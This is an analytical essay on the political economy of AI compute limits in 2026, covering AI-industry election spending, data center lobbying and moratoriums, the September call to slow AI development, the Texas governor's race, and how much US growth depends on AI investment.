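### Election spending by the AI industry

AI executives and investors funded both sides of the argument about regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Public First, which wants stricter rules, launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

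Public First, which favored stricter AI rules, probably spent more than Leading the Future. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Elon Musk put far more into the elections, over $445 million, but he has many political interests besides AI.

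The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June. Leading the Future lost some of its support as a result of the victory. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's employees, and another major donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

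Both networks then became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Leading the Future made an exception for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Committees linked to it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her race, depending on the count, and she lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

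Forty-one of the 48 candidates for Congress backed by Leading the Future won, compared with ten of the 17 backed by Public First. The difference is weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Some winners may not support the group's positions. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, received over $2 million in support from the group and then came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose.

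These totals are a poor measure of opposition to compute caps. The committees mainly disagreed about whether a single federal law should override the states' AI laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Also, the biggest donors were venture investors and founders of AI companies, who own shares, rather than the landlords and lenders who pay for campuses.

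The sums are tiny for an industry of this size, but that does not show that holders are indifferent to limits. Leading the Future's $54 million is about four cents for every $1,000 of rent that the hyperscalers have promised on leases that haven't begun. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1972 that political spending is usually tiny compared with what laws are worth to the people who spend it.

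Stopping a law is also easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A political committee that wanted to block a federal cap would need only 41 senators on its side, and it could rely on the president's veto if it lost in the Senate.

### Lobbying against moratoriums

The evidence that holders act on their interests is much stronger for moratoriums. More than 200 companies and groups lobbied the federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier, according to *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026). They included Google, Microsoft, Oracle, real estate developers and construction unions. Their topics included electricity rates, grid connections and a nationwide moratorium on new sites.

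Electric utilities were among the most active lobbyists. Pacific Gas and Electric spent $3.5 million on lobbying in the quarter and Southern Company $3.2 million, but these totals cover every issue the companies lobbied on. Federal filings also list the topics lobbied on but not the positions taken, so a utility that reports lobbying on data centers may want more of them, protection from their costs, or both. Cama credits the lobbying with holding off the national moratorium. Congressional leaders of both parties had declined to endorse that proposal, but they might have declined without any lobbying.

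The September campaign shows its members' aims more clearly. The group, called the American Infrastructure Alliance, wants to help states write data center standards in 2027 and hopes to avoid moratoriums in return (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). It began in seven states, including Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Its backers include OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and Blackstone's data center company, QTS.

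Blackstone has joined a campaign to prevent states from stopping construction, and this is the best single piece of evidence that investors oppose limits. Blackstone owns QTS, part-owns the Michigan campus, and has financed chips for CoreWeave and Anthropic. It would lose money on some of these investments if a state stopped construction.

The unions have a different stake because the electrical workers, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators they represent earn their wages while a campus is being built. A freeze on new sites would hurt these workers immediately. A limit on training runs would affect them only if it led developers to build less, so the unions' support for the alliance is weak evidence of how they would react to such a limit.

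Some local officials are on the same side. In Kokomo, Indiana, Mayor Tyler Moore supports a proposed 476-acre campus that he says will bring $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once complete in 2033. The developer, Digital Realty, belongs to the alliance. Moore's conditions include local union labor and no tax abatements, and the business manager of the local electricians' union called his approach "spot on", according to Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* (2026). Once schools and services depend on that revenue, officials would have much the same interest as bondholders in keeping the campus busy.

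Kokomo is not typical of Indiana, where at least 24 counties had passed moratoriums on data centers by August and three had banned them outright. In a survey that the alliance paid for, 19% of Indiana residents supported new data centers. Support rose to 44%, still short of a majority, when residents were told of the alliance's proposed standards.

The industry has been willing to accept some rules to avoid worse ones. The Data Center Coalition, its main trade group, says members should pay the full cost of their electricity. But when a House committee narrowed a bill on that subject so that it covered only large computing sites, the coalition's president, Josh Levi, objected that Congress was singling out one industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The House passed the bill 417 to 3, but Senate Democrats blocked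 it. They had reason to want a stronger bill, since this one would only require state regulators to consider a standard.

Donations in Texas suggest that holders sometimes give to politicians who act against them. Donors with ties to data centers gave Governor Greg Abbott about $9 million from July 2025, 13% of what he raised, according to a Texas Tribune analysis in KSAT's *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center-related donors* (2026). They gave $1.5 million in June 2026, the month he called for ending the industry's tax break. After he paused approvals for new grid connections in August, they gave $2.8 million, their largest monthly total. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, received one such donation, of $25,000.

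Jim Henson, a political scientist at the University of Texas, thought the donors expected a negotiated settlement and wanted to be part of the talks. His explanation fits the timing better than the idea that they were rewarding Abbott's policies. The Tribune's total includes donors with only indirect links to data centers. The largest of the donors it counted was Joe Gebbia, a founder of Airbnb, who was included because he sits on Tesla's board. The total is $4.9 million if it includes only people and companies that develop, own or operate data centers.

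### What lenders have done about compute caps

A county moratorium limits where a developer can build, while a national or international cap limits the total amount of computing. Depp (2026), a critic of moratoriums, points out in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* that when one place refuses a data center, the developer builds it elsewhere. The owner of the rejected site loses money, but a lender with loans in a dozen states may lose nothing. Developers could not escape a nationwide cap by moving to another county, so lenders would have more reason to oppose it than a local ban.

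Holders don't appear to have started opposing compute limits. None of the lobbying, donations or campaigns described here shows a lender opposing a limit on training runs, on the size of sites nationally, or on the stock of chips. The nearest case is the lobbying on the federal moratorium bill, which would freeze new sites. Blackstone's alliance is campaigning in the states, and it presents its standards as an alternative to bans on construction.

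The lack of such a record is weak evidence that lenders would accept a cap. No government has adopted the MIRI draft treaty, and companies seldom pay lobbyists to fight drafts. Lenders can also leave lobbying to their borrowers, who already have offices in Washington. Nvidia spent $2.2 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, each a company record, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). They lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and electricity costs.

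Executives at fund managers have given money to politicians, but their interest in data centers can't be separated from their other motives. The Republican committee for Senate elections received about $940,000 from executives at Apollo, Blackstone, Blue Owl and KKR between January 2025 and autumn 2026, according to American Journal News' *Data center donors pour millions into competitive U.S. Senate races* (2026). Nearly $600,000 of that came from one Apollo executive. Private equity firms also care about taxes and financial regulation, and their executives gave to Republicans long before the firms lent to data centers.

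Many investors may not be worried about opposition to data centers. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* reports that investors expected much of it to fade after the November elections and thought they could build in other states if it didn't. A Wall Street executive told Axios that "capital is underwriting decades of demand while politics runs to the next election."

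Lenders can also sell their data center bonds or ask for more interest on new ones, which is easier than lobbying. They did both in October and November. This makes building more expensive, so a threatened cap can slow construction even if it never passes. Holders who can't leave easily, such as utilities, developers and campus owners, have been much more active in politics than the bondholders and savers who put up most of the money.

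### The September call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies needed more time to build safeguards after a series of security breaches. Altman and Musk quickly said they supported it. All three run companies with large payments to make. Anthropic had signed its 20-year Kentucky leases, Oracle was building much of its capacity for OpenAI, and Musk's SpaceX was about to lease some $40 billion of chips.

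Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the clearest evidence against the idea that people with money in AI always resist limits, but it did not ask for a compute cap. It proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these would directly stop a company from filling a campus with chips. If capital spending continued regardless, as GlobalCapital argues it would, the slowdown would cost landlords and lenders very little.

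SpaceX's later conduct supports that reading. Six weeks after Musk backed the call, the company announced its chip lease, and investors readily bought the notes. Evidently neither Musk nor the lenders saw a conflict between slowing development and buying more chips.

A company might want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. If Anthropic trained smaller models while OpenAI did not, Anthropic could lose customers and still owe its rent. If both slowed, each might keep its customers and avoid the cost of racing. Tenants therefore have a reason to support a limit that also binds their rivals. Their landlords and chip lenders lack that reason because they earn money from the race. OpenAI's lobbying for antitrust protection when companies share information would be consistent with support for a shared limit, though the company may only have wanted to exchange security warnings.

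Altman did accept one cost. According to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, he told Fortune on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year while it focused on safety. Technology shares were also falling, which gave him another reason to wait.

OpenAI's leaders have also acted in opposite directions. Brockman and his wife gave about $50 million in the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, 2026). The employees who objected to his donations probably own shares in OpenAI or have been promised some, so they would share in its losses. Staff at the large AI companies also organized the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations to support stricter rules (Brookings, *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI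 power*, 2026). Financial interest explains their activism less well than a chief executive's, because most of them would gain nothing from a reputation for caution.

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, writing that "the only one that is happy about it is China". China's foreign ministry also rejected it, complaining of "fearmongering". Any treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would need both governments to lead it. Trump's stated objection was about rivalry with China, not investors' losses, so it is poor evidence that holders had influenced him. Holders can still use that objection to oppose a limit on national security grounds without mentioning their own money. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* makes the same case against moratoriums.

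Stock investors reacted badly, but it is unclear how strongly. NDTV says that the argument over a slowdown helped end a recovery in a semiconductor index, which was then 19% below its June peak. Much of that fall may have come earlier, since technology shares had been dropping through July. Ten-year Treasury yields had also recently passed 5%, which lowers the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at Ameriprise, said that slower development would probably mean less capital spending, the opposite of GlobalCapital's view. If he is right, a slowdown would threaten suppliers of chips and cooling equipment more than anything in Amodei's list would.

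### New York, Texas and the November elections

Some governments have restricted data center construction despite the money involved. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped new permits for large data centers for up to a year while regulators write stronger rules on electricity costs and the environment. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country. Blackstone, Apollo and KKR, which are among the largest AI lenders, all have their headquarters in New York City.

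New York was an easy place to start, however, because its lenders had little to lose there. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis research that the order had delayed nearly one gigawatt by late October. SemiAnalysis thinks the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts nationally in 2027. A pause on about 2% of a year's construction would not have shown whether lenders would resist limits.

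Local governments acted far more often. Davis and Olson count over 300 local moratoriums, including 173 passed in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. Data Center Watch, cited by Brookings, found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. Another 43 cities voted for restrictions in November.

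Lock-in theory tends to leave out local opponents. Each new campus gives lenders, unions and a utility a reason to defend it, but it also gives neighbors a reason to object, and opposition seems to have grown faster. The number of groups lobbying Washington on data centers roughly doubled in a year, while the monthly count of new moratoriums rose about twentyfold. These numbers can't be compared directly, because a county board and Google have very different power.

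Texas is a harder test because it has about a quarter of planned American capacity. Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on data centers, despite the industry's donations to Abbott. Miller and colleagues report that Musk spent roughly $224 million on Texas Republicans, who lost nearly all the statewide races. The cost of living and the war in Iran also contributed to their losses. *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk* suggests that the new governors could subject half of proposed American AI capacity to stricter scrutiny.

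In addition to his pause on grid connections, Abbott, a Republican, had ordered the state's environmental agency in September to stop issuing permits for data centers, although a public radio report found that it kept issuing some (Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026)). His Democratic opponent wanted a firmer pause.

Hinojosa's position is much milder than a compute cap. She would stop new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that her conditions include union labor and an end to non-disclosure agreements. Asianet Newsable's *Texas Goes Blue* reports that she also wants data centers to pay for transmission lines and lose their tax breaks, and communities to have more say. "It is not that I hate data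 centers," she told CNN. A developer that met these terms could presumably build a campus of any size.

This makes her moratorium a bargaining position, and the industry has treated it as one. The Data Center Coalition says its members will keep building, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026), and Trump said he would work with states that want the projects. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said there was plenty of room for growth. In October, Trump had suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend". The White House was looking for ways to make data centers popular without accepting that there should be fewer of them.

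Investors were less calm. On November 4, the day after the vote, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet opened higher while CoreWeave fell more than 5%. On November 5, the Nasdaq index fell more than 5% by midday and a Morgan Stanley index of neocloud shares fell 12%, Freedom Bunker reports. Companies that depend on borrowing and new sites did worse than the hyperscalers on both days, which is roughly what one would expect if investors were worried about restrictions on building. Nobody can tell from share prices how much of the November 5 fall was due to Texas.

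The next evidence will come from the legislature. By the time Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, developers, unions and utilities will have had two months to argue for exemptions. The infrastructure alliance chose Texas as one of its first states before the election was decided.

### The economy's dependence on AI spending

A government might hesitate to cap AI computing even if no holder lobbied against it. AI-related investment accounted for about half of America's roughly 2% economic growth over the year to September 2026, according to Bloomberg Economics estimates reported by NDTV. Goldman Sachs puts this year's AI investment at about $600 billion, or 2% of GDP.

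Growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next, and not on its level:

contribution to growth = (*I*₁ − *I*₀) / *Y*₀

*I*₁ is AI investment this year, *I*₀ is AI investment last year and *Y*₀ is last year's GDP. In an economy of about $30 trillion, a contribution of one percentage point means that AI investment rose by about $300 billion. This is close to the increase in the four largest hyperscalers' capital spending between 2025 and 2026. If the rest of the economy goes on adding one point of growth a year, the effect of different levels of AI investment next year would be roughly as follows:

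| AI investment next year | Change | AI's contribution | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 billion | up $300 billion | 1.0 point | 2.0% |
| $600 billion | none | none | 1.0% |
| $400 billion | down $200 billion | −0.7 points | 0.3% |
| $300 billion | down $300 billion | −1.0 point | none |

A cap that held spending at its current level would therefore halve growth for a year, and one that cut spending by half would stop growth. These are upper estimates of the direct loss. Imported chips do not count toward American output, so losing them would reduce growth by less than the table implies, unless Bloomberg's estimate already allows for that. Electricians and lenders could also move from data centers to other work, though not immediately.

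A fall in stock prices could make the loss larger. The S&P 500 has gained nearly $33 trillion since late 2022, and almost three-quarters of its rise came from 20 companies, most of them tied to AI. Rich households, which own most shares and account for a large part of consumer spending, would probably spend less if those gains disappeared. A president facing an election would have to weigh these effects against a danger from AI that many voters can't see.

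Limits that take effect slowly would reduce the problem. SemiAnalysis says nearly half of the capacity due in 2027 is already at an advanced stage of construction, so a freeze that exempted it would preserve much of next year's spending. Even without a cap, growth will lose this support once spending stops rising, and lenders may cause that. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, warned in August that the Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as 50% if AI spending did not pay off.

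Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that AI spending is a bubble, with companies spending far more than their likely revenue justifies, and that its collapse could do more damage than the dot-com crash. In The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*, he argues that a pause on new sites would give revenue time to catch up. He concedes that construction and manufacturing workers would lose jobs, and hopes the pause would last less than a year.

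Which conclusion is right depends on whether the spending would fall anyway. If it would, an early pause makes the loss come sooner but smaller, and prevents some bad loans. If AI revenue is going to justify the campuses, a pause gives up growth, and its only benefit is whatever it adds to safety. Bernstein's argument applies only to a short pause, since a permanent freeze would stop profitable projects as well as bad ones.

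AI Now's prediction that the government will rescue the companies remains untested. The newsletter *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that progressive House members introduced a resolution on October 29 against any bailout if the AI bubble bursts, though nobody had proposed a bailout. A promise not to bail out the companies might make lenders more careful, but a later Congress could break it during a crash.
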